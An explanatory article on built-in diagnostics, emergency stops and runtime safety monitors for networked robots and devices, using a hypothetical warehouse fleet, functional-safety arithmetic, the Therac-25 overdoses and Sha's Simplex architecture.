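# Built-in diagnostics and shutdown controls for networked machines, connected devices and robots

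## What built-in diagnostics and controls are, and what a network changes

Built-in diagnostics detect faults in a machine, and shutdown controls bring it to a state where it does little or no harm. Lifts, boilers and factory presses had both long before computers controlled them. Detecting faults and stopping a machine safely become harder when software controls it and a network connects it to servers, supervisors and other machines, because the people who might notice a fault or press a stop button may be in another building or country. These networked machines range from warehouse robots and driverless cars to thermostats and security cameras.

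In a hypothetical warehouse, 100 mobile robots carry goods between shelves and packing stations at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. Each robot has a laser scanner at the front, sensors that count wheel turns, two motors, a brake and a battery. A server in the building assigns jobs and routes over Wi-Fi. One supervisor watches the fleet on a screen, pickers and cleaners cross the aisles on foot, and the manufacturer sends out new software every few weeks. Real fleets can be far larger. Amazon has deployed its millionth robot, GeekWire reported, and is rolling out DeepFleet, an AI system that directs robot traffic across its warehouses.

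### From a fault to an injury

Each robot in the warehouse runs a control loop many times a second. Its sensors measure its position and what lies ahead, its software sets a speed and direction, and its motors and brake carry them out. The server runs a slower loop to plan routes. The difference in speed matters for safety. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on learned software, notes that high-level planning can tolerate variable delay, while braking and balance need predictable timing on the machine itself.

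*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the source of much of the vocabulary for what goes wrong in such a loop. A fault is the underlying cause, an error is the part of the system's internal state that the fault has made wrong, and a failure is a departure from correct service. Suppose a forklift knocks the scanner on robot 37 five degrees out of line. The misalignment is a fault. The robot's map now shows a picker, six metres ahead, half a metre to one side of where she is standing, which is an error. The robot doesn't slow down when it should, which is a failure, and the picker will be harmed if she doesn't get out of the way.

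The chain often stops before it gets that far. A defect in the routine for low batteries stays dormant until the first battery runs low. New data may overwrite a wrong value before any software uses it, and a robot that fails to slow down in an empty aisle hurts nobody. The chain can also continue from one machine to the next. *A Survey on Resilience in the IoT* (2021) applies the same scheme to the "Internet of Things", meaning everyday objects with a network connection. It treats a failure of component A as an external fault for component B when B relies on A's results. If the warehouse server sends out last week's floor plan, the server has failed, and every robot that loads the plan has a fault in its data.

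Not all engineers use these words the same way. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) contrasts the chain above, which the security engineer Ross Anderson also uses, with the usage of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats failures as only one kind of fault. For most purposes, it is enough to define a fault broadly as any defect or abnormal condition in hardware, software or data that can make a machine fail.

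In February 2019, an electrical fault in a battery charging unit started a fire at an Ocado grocery warehouse in Andover, England. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019) gives the times from the fire service's report. The fault ignited the plastic lid of a robot at 01:41. The fire detection system did not detect the fire, and an engineer first saw it at 02:15. The sprinklers came on 11 minutes later, but Ocado's engineers then turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. It burned for four days and cost the company £100 million. Much of that loss came from the failure to detect the fire and the decision to turn off the sprinklers. Ocado later added heat sensors and local smoke detectors at its other centres, and removed the plastic lids from its robots so that there was less to burn.

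### What engineers can build in

Diagnostics are tests and measurements that detect faults in a machine, run by the machine itself or by a system watching it. At start-up, robot 37 could measure the position of a fixed reflector on the wall and compare it with the true position, which would reveal the five-degree error before the robot moved. Only diagnostics can reveal a fault that has not yet had any effect. However, they do not slow a machine down by themselves, and Yang and colleagues hold that a diagnosis is useful only if it triggers a suitable physical response. A watchdog, one of the simplest ways to combine diagnosis and response, is a timer inside the machine that forces a reset or a stop unless the software keeps signalling that it is running.

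A safety function is meant to prevent or limit a specific harm. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines it as a function that serves to eliminate or reduce a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. In the warehouse, the robot slows when its scanner detects anything within a set distance and stops when the object is closer still. This works when a picker steps out from behind a shelf, even if the robot has no fault for diagnostics to detect. A safety function covers only the hazards its designers thought of, and it can itself break. Functional safety is the engineering discipline of making such functions work when needed, including when parts fail.

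Stop controls let a person halt the machine for reasons no sensor measures, such as a smell of burning or a colleague trapped behind a rack. A normal stop ends ordinary work. An emergency stop has its own device, usually a red button, and stays in force until someone deliberately releases it. A remote stop is a command sent over a network. All of these work only if someone notices the problem and has time to act, and a robot in the warehouse travels 1.5 metres in each second a picker takes to reach the button. The European regulation therefore treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

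Yang and colleagues recommend that logs identify the software version, hardware configuration and current task. They also want logs to record what the sensors observed, which actions the software proposed, which the machine carried out, and who intervened and when, using clocks synchronized across the system. Logs cannot stop an accident as it happens, but they can show patterns that aren't visible in any single event. If robot 37 brakes hard at the same corner every afternoon, each stop looks like a safety function working correctly, and only a week of logs shows that the corner or the scanner needs attention.

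### Delay, silence and shared failure

Before machines had networks, a fault in one of them mostly stayed there. A network changes this in at least five ways.

Delay is the easiest to calculate. A robot moving at speed *v* that reacts after a time *t* and then brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If the warehouse robots move at 1.5 metres per second and brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, braking alone takes 0.75 metres. If the robot's own computer reacts in 0.1 seconds, the total is 0.9 metres. If the order to brake has to come from the server and takes 0.6 seconds, the total is 1.65 metres, enough to turn a near miss into a collision. Such delays can be frequent across a fleet even when the network is fast on average. If one message in 10,000 arrives that late, 100 robots exchanging ten messages a second each will have a late message about six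 times a minute.

Networks can lose messages, so silence on the link may mean that there is nothing to report or that the link is dead. To tell the difference, designers add a heartbeat, a regular message whose absence signals a problem. Similarly, a supervisor who presses "stop" and gets no confirmation cannot tell whether the command was lost and the robot is still moving, or the robot has stopped and its reply was lost. Yang and colleagues observe that in systems spread over robots, servers and operator stations, partial failure is more common than total failure. For example, a robot with working brakes and a working scanner may not receive the message that an aisle has closed. For each service that can become unavailable, someone has to decide in advance what the robot may keep doing without it.

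Sharing a server or a piece of software changes the pattern of failures more than their number. If each of 100 robots has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day, independently of the others, the fleet loses one robot every ten days on average, and two or more on the same day only about one day in 200. If the robots never break down on their own, but the software they share has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day, the average loss is still one robot every ten days. But all 100 robots now fail together, on average one day in 1,000, with one supervisor to deal with them. Avižienis and colleagues call failures of this kind common-mode failures.

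Something similar happened on a small scale in Chicago on 31 August 2026, when several Coco delivery robots blocked a pavement. The company said a deployment error had made them all reroute at once as they left their station (ABC11, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). Fleet operators also cannot assume that large, well-funded central systems will stay up. Nandlall (2026), in *Eight outages in six days*, examines a run of outages that hit Microsoft, Apple and the US Federal Aviation Administration within days of each other.

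Central servers remain popular because connecting machines directly has drawbacks too. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) warns that possible connections multiply much faster than components, with up to 45 connections among ten components. By the same arithmetic, 100 robots that all communicate directly with one another have 4,950 links that could fail. Using a central server reduces this to 100 links, but all the robots then depend on that server.

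A network also gives outsiders a way in. An intruder who has stolen the supervisor's password can send a start command over the same channel that carries the supervisor's stop command. An attacker can also feed false readings to the sensors' software, or flood the link so that a protective command arrives late. Avižienis and colleagues classify a weakness that lets such an attack succeed as itself a fault, already present in the machine before the attack.

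Finally, an update can change how a machine behaves years after its owner bought it. In January 2016 a faulty software update drained the batteries of Nest thermostats, so they could no longer control the heating. INCOSE describes an owner whose unoccupied second home, 450 miles away, had no heat in freezing weather, although nothing in the house had worn out or broken.

### Machines with and without an operator

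That owner knew the thermostat was offline, but he could do little more than write on Twitter that he hoped his pipes would not burst. His case shows how much a connected device in an empty house differs from a supervised robot, even when both have good diagnostics.

A fixed security camera on the warehouse wall has no moving parts and cannot run anyone over. If its picture freezes, the harm comes from what it no longer shows, and weeks may pass before anyone looks. Usually nobody has the job of answering its alarms, so its diagnostics must either trigger an automatic response, such as a restart, or report to a manufacturer who may not be watching. The robots, by contrast, have a person on duty. According to CEMA, the association of Europe's farm machinery makers, the new European rules require an autonomous machine to send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart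 it. For unsupervised machinery, the same rules require a sound or light signal where a fault could endanger people. That signal helps protect people within sight or earshot but doesn't reach an owner 450 miles away.

### Why testing before sale is not enough

A manufacturer can test a robot thoroughly and still know little about what it will do in a particular building, partly for statistical reasons. If one robot drives for 1,000 hours without a collision, the manufacturer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only collision rates above about three per 1,000 hours. The fleet of 100 robots drives 1,000 hours in a single ten-hour shift, so the test result is still compatible with an average of about three collisions per shift. Even this limit holds only if the warehouse resembles the test track.

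EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* argues that no certification process can foresee how sites vary, for example between a new building and a 40-year-old distribution centre with mixed flooring and columns in varied places. R15.08 Part 2, an American standard for mobile robots, now calls for the companies that deploy them to assess the risks of their own site before installation. The article also describes a 2018 accident at a New Jersey fulfilment centre, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. By this account the robot did what its designers intended, so a test for faults would have passed it, but nobody had considered what it was carrying.

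Learned software is hard to test because its behavior depends on a very large number of internal values set by training on examples, not on rules that programmers write line by line. No one can tell from these values what a robot will do when a worker in a reflective jacket stands in front of a mirror, and testers can sample such situations but cannot list them all. Each retraining also produces, in effect, a somewhat different machine. Yang and colleagues list other changes that can void earlier test results without any visible failure, including new firmware, a recalibrated sensor, a different payload, a change to the network and new users. They don't conclude that every change requires a full retest, but they want an analysis of what each change affects and monitoring while the machine is in use, since a clean record in the field may also reflect light use, incomplete reporting or luck.

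### Four views of where protection should sit

Many robot makers and functional-safety engineers want to put protection inside the machine, in simple parts that keep working after the sale without the network or the AI. EHS Today's article takes this position for warehouse robots.

Control engineers and aviation researchers have developed a different arrangement, in which a complex controller operates the machine and a much simpler, independent monitor checks it against stated rules. When the machine nears a safety limit, the monitor switches control to a fallback controller that engineers could verify more fully than the complex one.

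Companies that run robot fleets and driverless taxis rely heavily on remote supervisors, who can understand an unusual situation, help the machine out of it or stop it. European machinery rules now provide for such supervisors.

Some security researchers and advocates of owners' rights want to keep remote control of machines to a minimum. A switch that lets a manufacturer or a government stop a machine can also be used by an attacker, or used against the owner.

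These camps overlap, but they disagree about whether stopping a machine makes it safe, whether diagnostics can find a fault in time to act on it, and how much the law should prescribe. The European Union has already adopted a new machinery regulation. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, it is meant to improve on the 2006 directive's coverage of mobile robots, connected equipment and AI that learns.

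## The case for protection that works without the network

Functional-safety engineers want safeguards against injury to be built into the machine, independent of its ordinary software, and to keep working when the network is down. A server may assign jobs and a remote supervisor may order a stop, but nobody's safety should depend on either. In the warehouse, each robot would have a small separate circuit that connects the laser scanner to the motors and brake and can stop the robot whatever the navigation software is doing. A network command could also stop the robot, but could not cancel a stop triggered by this circuit. An intruder with the supervisor's password could then send robots to the wrong shelves, but could not drive one into a picker its scanner had detected.

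The same reasoning applies to devices that don't move. When the faulty update drained the Nest thermostats' batteries, a cheap mechanical thermostat connected alongside and set to 5°C would still have turned on the heating before the pipes froze.

### How far a robot travels before it stops

The simplest argument for local protection is that it shortens the stopping distance. A warehouse robot whose own circuit reacts in 0.1 seconds stops in 0.90 metres, including 0.75 metres of braking. If a remote supervisor instead has to receive a camera image, notice the picker and press "stop", and this takes two seconds, the robot travels 3 metres before it begins to brake and 3.75 metres in total. Better brakes would hardly help, because most of that distance comes from the delay.

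If shelves hide a picker until the robot is two metres away, the local circuit stops the robot 1.1 metres from her. The remote order arrives two-thirds of a second after the robot hits her at full speed. At that range, any delay longer than 0.83 seconds ends in a collision.

These figures assume that the picker stands still. If she walks towards the robot at the same 1.5 metres per second, she covers 1.65 metres in the 1.1 seconds the robot needs to react and brake, so the two must start at least 2.55 metres apart. With the two-second delay, they must start at least 8.25 metres apart. The figures also assume good brakes and a dry floor. A heavy load or a wet patch that halves the braking rate doubles the braking distance to 1.5 metres. In *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of its technical manual, the US workplace safety agency OSHA therefore tells employers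 to keep checking stopping performance and safety distances after a robot enters service.

### Watchdogs, self-tests and paired channels

A protective circuit can fail, and nobody may notice until it is needed, such as when a warehouse picker steps out from behind a shelf. Engineers use several methods to find such failures earlier.

A watchdog counts down on its own clock, for example from 50 milliseconds, and restarts the count each time the control software signals that it has completed a full cycle. A warehouse robot moves 7.5 centimetres in those 50 milliseconds. The signal should be sent only after every important task has finished, because a background routine could keep sending it after the navigation loop has frozen. Some watchdogs also trip when the signal arrives too early, which can happen if the software skips steps. But no watchdog can check whether the software's results are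 right. Robot 37, with its scanner five degrees out of line, would signal its watchdog on time while steering by a wrong map.

Self-tests look for broken hardware directly. The safety computer can write a pattern into its memory and read it back, recompute a checksum of its stored program, and run a calculation with a known answer. It can also switch off its motor output for a moment too short to affect the motor, and confirm that the voltage dropped. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a guide from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, prefer automatic tests. In their experience, people often neglect manual ones through idleness, work pressure or poor organisation.

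How often a test should run depends on how often people need the protection. For a single circuit that tests itself, Hauke and colleagues consider it sufficient to test 100 times as often as the protection is needed. If someone steps in front of a robot every 12 minutes on average, the robot should test its stopping circuit about every seven seconds. Testing every 29 seconds, or about 25 times as often as the protection is needed, raises the probability of failure by at most about 10%. Testing at the moment the protection is needed can also be enough, if it leaves the robot time to reach a safe state before anyone is harmed.

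For functions that could cause serious injury, designers often add a second channel. Each channel reads the sensor, determines whether to stop, and controls its own switch in the motor's power supply, so either can stop the robot alone. The channels also compare their results. If one detects an obstacle at two metres and the other detects a clear aisle, the comparison can't show which is wrong, so the robot stops. This design causes more unnecessary stops, because a fault in either channel can trigger one. But it can be tested less often, because the robot becomes dangerous only if one channel fails and the other also fails before a test finds the first failure. For processor and memory tests in two-channel systems, Hauke and colleagues report that testing once a shift has worked well in practice, and once an hour for the strictest designs.

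### Interlocks and the emergency stop circuit

An interlock physically prevents a dangerous action unless some condition holds. For example, the warehouse robots could have a contact in the charging socket that disconnects the drive motors while a plug is inserted. If a software error then caused a command to drive away from the charger, the motors would have no power. The OSHA manual describes similar devices for robot arms, which limit an arm's reach regardless of what the control program does.

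The emergency stop, which European law requires on most machinery, traditionally works through a loop of wire. In a battery-powered robot, current flows through the closed contacts of the red button to the coil of a relay, an electrically operated switch. While it flows, the relay connects the motors to the battery and an electromagnet holds the brake open. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart and stops the current. One spring then opens the relay, which cuts power to the motors, and another closes the brake. A broken wire or loose plug also interrupts the current, so most faults in the loop stop the robot instead of disabling the button. Releasing the button should only permit a new start command, not restart the robot.

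A relay's contacts can weld together, and often the only way to discover this is to try to open them. Designers therefore put two relays in series and monitor the position of each. Hauke and colleagues say such relays should be tested at least once a month for the most demanding safety functions and at least once a year for the next level down. They also warn that switches connected in series can mask one another's faults.

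One of OSHA's accident examples shows why restarting a robot deserves as much care as stopping it. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor's signal allowed the robot to resume its programmed path, and the robot struck the worker.

Makers of robot arms still rely on physical switches for safety functions. Shida (2026) writes in *What evolving robot standards mean for implementations of cobots* that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, requires safety functions on hand-held control units to have dedicated wiring instead of touchscreen buttons. One such switch allows the robot to move only while the operator holds it in a middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard, as a person might in a panic, stops the robot. Shida works for a company that sells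 these switches, but OSHA, a US government regulator, also describes the three-position device as a requirement of the American standard.

### Three ways to stop a motor

Cutting the power immediately is not always the quickest way to stop a machine. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019) explains them with examples.

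A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. It needs very little equipment, but a motor without power coasts. If a warehouse robot had no separate brake and friction slowed it by 0.15 metres per second squared, it would roll for 7.5 metres. A raised load could also drop, so designers may need to add a mechanical brake.

In a category 1 stop, the motors stay powered while they brake the machine and lose power once it has stopped. The robot stops in the usual 0.75 metres and then cannot start unexpectedly. But the braking depends on a motor controller that may be faulty. In one version, a timer cuts the power after a fixed delay. Werner and colleagues point out that nothing monitors the braking during this delay, so the motor could run on or even accelerate. With a delay of 1.2 seconds, a robot that failed to brake would travel 1.8 metres at full speed before losing power.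 A safer version monitors the motor's deceleration and cuts the power as soon as it departs from the expected curve. Werner and colleagues consider this monitoring essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tonnes and could break loose if a defective controller sped it up.

A category 2 stop also brakes the machine under control but leaves the power on, so a robot on a sloping loading dock can hold its position and resume as soon as the way is clear. OSHA describes this kind of stop for robots that share a space with workers. Sensors must keep tracking the workers, and any movement of the robot must trigger an immediate stop. IEC 60204-1 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because the motors could still move the machine after a category 2 stop. Most examples in Werner and colleagues' guide assume that a machine without power is safe, which is not always true.

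### How often the protection itself fails

Any circuit can fail, so engineers estimate how often a protective function will fail dangerously, meaning that it won't work when needed. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions needed more than once a year, Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, gives the SIL 2 range as at least one but fewer than ten dangerous failures per ten million hours. SIL 3 is ten times stricter, from one to ten per hundred million hours. ISO 13849, the machinery standard that Hauke and colleagues explain, uses the same ranges for the two highest of its five performance levels.

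The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on the danger. Pilz, which makes safety equipment, explains how engineers choose the level in *IEC 62061*, its guide to the machinery standard of the same name. They score the severity of the possible harm, how often people are exposed, how probable the hazardous event is and whether those people could avoid it. In Pilz's example, a severity of 3 with scores of 4, 5 and 5 for the other factors leads to SIL 3.

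Suppose a warehouse robot's stopping function, from scanner to brake, fails dangerously twice per million hours. Diagnostic coverage (*DC*) is the share of those failures, weighted by rate, that self-tests detect. If the total rate of dangerous failures is *λ*, the undetected rate is (1 − *DC*)*λ*. The last column below assumes that the 100 robots together drive 1,000 hours per shift, 300 shifts a year.

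| Diagnostic coverage | Undetected dangerous failures per hour | Range | Average time between them across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 in a million | SIL 1 | 1.7 years |
| 90% | 2 in ten million | SIL 2 | 17 years |
| 99% | 2 in a hundred million | SIL 3 | 167 years |

Raising coverage from 90% to 99% catches nine-tenths of the failures that the first set of tests missed. This matters a great deal in a busy warehouse, where a picker is likely to step in front of a robot within minutes of an undetected failure.

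These results depend on the failure rate staying constant, which Hauke and colleagues accept for up to 20 years if the owner replaces worn parts in time. The results also depend on the robot reaching a safe state quickly after every detected failure, and on the coverage figure being right for the particular machine. Hauke and colleagues note that some detection methods catch anywhere from none to 99% of faults, depending on the application. To claim a SIL, a system must fall within that level's range and also meet the standard's requirements for its structure and for how engineers develop it.

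The rate must cover every part of the function, so a robot built from SIL 3 components doesn't necessarily meet SIL 3 itself. Schneider Electric, another supplier, instructs designers to add the failure rates of the whole chain and compare the sum with the limit. If the scanner, the safety computer and the brake control each have four undetected dangerous failures per hundred million hours, each alone meets the SIL 3 limit. Together they have 12, which meets only SIL 2.

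### What a second channel gains

On paper, two channels can be very reliable. Suppose that each has two dangerous failures per million hours and that a test every ten hours finds any failure. If the channels fail independently, the robot loses its protection only when the second channel fails after the first but before the next test. With a failure rate *λ* and a test interval *T*, this happens at a rate of about *λ*²*T*, or four times in 100 billion hours, so the second channel appears to make the robot 50,000 times safer.

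Real channels share a battery, a casing, a temperature and often a circuit board. A coolant leak or a voltage surge can disable both at once, and comparing their outputs won't reveal the problem if both give the same wrong answer. Engineers represent this with a beta factor, *β*, the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures that also affect the other. Common-cause failures occur at the rate *βλ*. If *β* is 10%, the rate is two per ten million hours, 5,000 times the rate of independent double failures. The robot is only ten times safer than with one channel, no better than with a single channel whose self-tests catch 90% of failures. If *β* is 2%, the rate is four per hundred million hours and the robot is fifty times safer. Hauke and colleagues likewise write that a beta factor of 10% or more almost completely wipes out the benefit of the second channel, while 2% or less keeps the problem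 to a justifiable level.

*β* is hard to measure for a new design, so ISO 13849 uses a checklist with a maximum of 100 points. Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference earns 25 points, channels of different design earn 20, and physical separation of their wiring earns 15. A design needs at least 65 points, which the standard's simplified method treats as equivalent to a *β* of 2%. The score is a rough substitute for measurement, since two identical channels that earned all the other points would score 80 and pass, even though they would share any design error.

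### The Therac-25 overdoses

The engineers' best-known case, the Therac-25, involved no network. Between June 1985 and January 1987, this computer-controlled radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, killing some of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, regulators' files and other documents.

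The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, a beam about 100 times stronger hit a metal target, and a filter evened out and greatly weakened the resulting X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode, so running the strong beam with the wrong equipment in place could be catastrophic. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor the spreading of the electron beam, along with mechanical interlocks. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), did not duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and instead relied on software, including to check the turntable's position.

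On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time. When she turned on the beam, the machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine listed this as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202 and labelled the interruption a "treatment pause", a low-priority problem. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did after a pause, and the machine fired again.

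The patient had received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, against a prescribed dose of 180, and died five months later. On the day of the treatment, the video link to the room was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The dose reading was low because the intense beam had overloaded the detectors. Three weeks after the overdose, the same error fatally injured another patient in Tyler. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction, which appeared only when she edited the data quickly.

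Many other messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that most malfunctions did not involve patient safety. She had learned in training that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. In Hamilton, Ontario, the display had shown "no dose" after each of five attempts to treat a patient, although the patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

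The most useful evidence about interlocks comes from the Therac-20, the older machine. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. Frank Borger, the physicist there, traced this to unusual ways of editing the treatment data and found the same software error that had caused the Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on. This is close to a controlled comparison, since the two machines shared the faulty software but not the protective hardware.

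AECL added that hardware only after several more accidents. In September 1985, after the Hamilton overdose, a consultant recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position, and the Canadian regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not install one then, and four more overdoses followed, including one at Yakima, Washington, that involved the turntable's position. In 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. The corrected machines had a turntable interlock and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. In tests of the original design, the beam had run for about 0.3 seconds before it shut off. An FDA official wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

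Leveson and Turner advise engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and to design systems so that no single software error can cause a catastrophe. They also argue that the accidents had causes besides the missing interlocks. AECL was slow to follow up reports of injuries, told hospitals that overdoses were impossible, and produced little documentation of its software. An interlock would not have corrected any of these problems, but it could have kept some of the patients alive while people corrected them.

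### What failure rates leave out

The Therac-25 also shows why calculated failure probabilities should not be taken on trust. AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number. The analysis excluded programming mistakes and assumed that only hardware faults and random disturbances could cause such errors. After the Hamilton accident, AECL changed a switch that it suspected was faulty, though it had never shown this, and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at the Yakima hospital later cited that figure to explain why they had not believed their machine could have injured a patient.

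Thirty years later, Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argued that many industries still made the same mistake. Parts wear out at rates engineers can measure, but a design error is present from the first day and causes harm whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Leveson holds that nobody can calculate the probability of a specific software flaw, and that anyone who knew enough about the flaw to do so could fix it instead. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about, someone had used a probability calculation to argue that the accident couldn't happen. She also argues that almost all such accidents come from flawed requirements, not from programs that fail to meet their requirements. For example, if a robot's scanner sits at ankle height because nobody thought of loads that hang from shelves, the robot can pass every self-test and still drive into a hanging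 load.

Learned software makes the problem harder. A vision system that fails to recognise a picker in a reflective jacket may have no broken part for a self-test to detect. Its error rate depends on how often such jackets appear, so a rate measured in one warehouse may be wrong for another. Running two copies doesn't help, because both will make the same mistake. The beta factor for errors of this kind is effectively 100%.

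Functional-safety engineers can reply that the arithmetic in their standards was never meant to cover design errors. IEC (2010), the part of IEC 61508 that gives worked examples, applies the probability calculations in its annexes specifically to hardware. Hauke and colleagues treat software and other design faults separately, through requirements for how engineers specify, write, review and test a program. A third edition of IEC 61508, expected in early 2027 according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, will make this division more explicit. The draft clarifies the difference between the safety level that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that its developers have achieved, meaning how well they have guarded against design errors. The draft of the software part also clarifies the use of formal methods, which check a program mathematically, and moves the analysis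 of possible software failures into the early design of the software's structure.

Their standards also limit how far high reliability figures can compensate for a weak design. Under ISO 13849, a designer can normally claim an average time to dangerous failure of no more than 100 years for one channel, however reliable its parts. A single channel without self-tests can reach no higher than the third of the five performance levels. These rules would not have exposed the error in the Therac-25's program, but they make it harder to justify a design like AECL's with one very low estimate of the probability of failure.

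The engineers' main answer, though, is to keep complicated software out of the protective function. Learned software can be allowed to choose the robot's route, and even to be wrong about the picker in the reflective jacket, as long as a simple scanner and brake still stop the robot in 0.90 metres. This answer is convincing where a simple sensor can measure the danger, as one could with the Therac-25's turntable. It is weaker for the hanging load, which an ankle-height scanner cannot detect but a camera with learned software may recognise. A designer can let the camera trigger additional stops without letting it override the scanner. The robot is then at least as well protected as without the camera, but its protection against hanging loads still depends on software whose failure rate nobody can calculate in advance.

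## The case for a simple monitor over a complex controller

Runtime-assurance researchers accept that nobody can predict how often learned software will fail. They try to make the machine safe anyway by adding a small, verified monitor that can overrule the software. If this works, the software can be wrong in any way without causing the particular harm the monitor guards against.

The complex controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force had begun installing less than two years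 earlier, predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS did not have to detect that the pilot was unconscious, because it needed only to calculate where the jet was heading and what maneuvers it could still make.

### Sha's Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, by the computer scientist Lui Sha. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that building several different versions of software makes it robust, and proposed relying on a simple version instead.

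*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting problem. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to verify. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order, is slow but easy to prove correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change items, and then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses bubble sort instead. The final list is always correct, even if a person did the "fast" sorting by hand. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes this approach, called Simplex, more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

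A single pass through a list can confirm that it is sorted, but no such check can tell whether a steering command is right. A robot might turn left to avoid a puddle or because its map is wrong. Sha's solution is to answer the easier question of whether a simple controller could still rescue the machine after it carries out the command. If not, the system rejects the command. Otherwise it allows the command without determining whether it is right.

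On a warehouse robot, the main controller would be the learned navigation software, which proposes a speed and direction many times a second. The fallback controller would only brake in a straight line until the robot stops. A decision module sits between the two controllers and the motors, and reads the robot's speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle. It passes on the main controller's command as long as the fallback could still stop the robot in time, and otherwise switches to the fallback. In the classic design, engineers verify the fallback and the decision module but not the main controller.

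The rule depends on knowing which states are recoverable, meaning that the fallback can still keep the machine safe. Some states are unrecoverable even though nothing bad has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash. If a machine is a distance *d* from a fixed obstacle and can brake at a rate *a*, its speed *v* is recoverable when *v*² ≤ 2*ad*, ignoring reaction time. A warehouse robot that brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared can therefore be moving at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is 0.75 metres from a shelf, but only 0.87 metres per second at 0.25 metres.

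Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and performs well over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses the older 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

### The switching rule for one warehouse robot

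A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second, whose brakes engage 0.1 seconds after the monitor orders a stop, needs 0.90 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot travels 15 centimetres between checks, so a monitor that switches to the fallback only when an obstacle is closer than 0.90 metres can act too late. Suppose it measures 1.00 metres and lets the robot continue. At the next check the distance is 0.85 metres. The monitor orders a stop, but the robot hits the obstacle at about 0.4 metres per second.

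The monitor therefore has to look one checking interval ahead. In the version that Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe, the decision module switches if the machine could leave the safe region before the next check. With a checking interval *T* and a reaction time *t*, the robot may continue at speed *v* only if

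*d* ≥ *v*(*T* + *t*) + *v*²/(2*a*).

For the warehouse robot, the right-hand side is 1.05 metres. The monitor now switches when it measures 1.00 metres, and the robot stops 10 centimetres short of the obstacle. A monitor that checked only twice a second would need 1.65 metres and would brake for many obstacles the navigation software was about to steer around.

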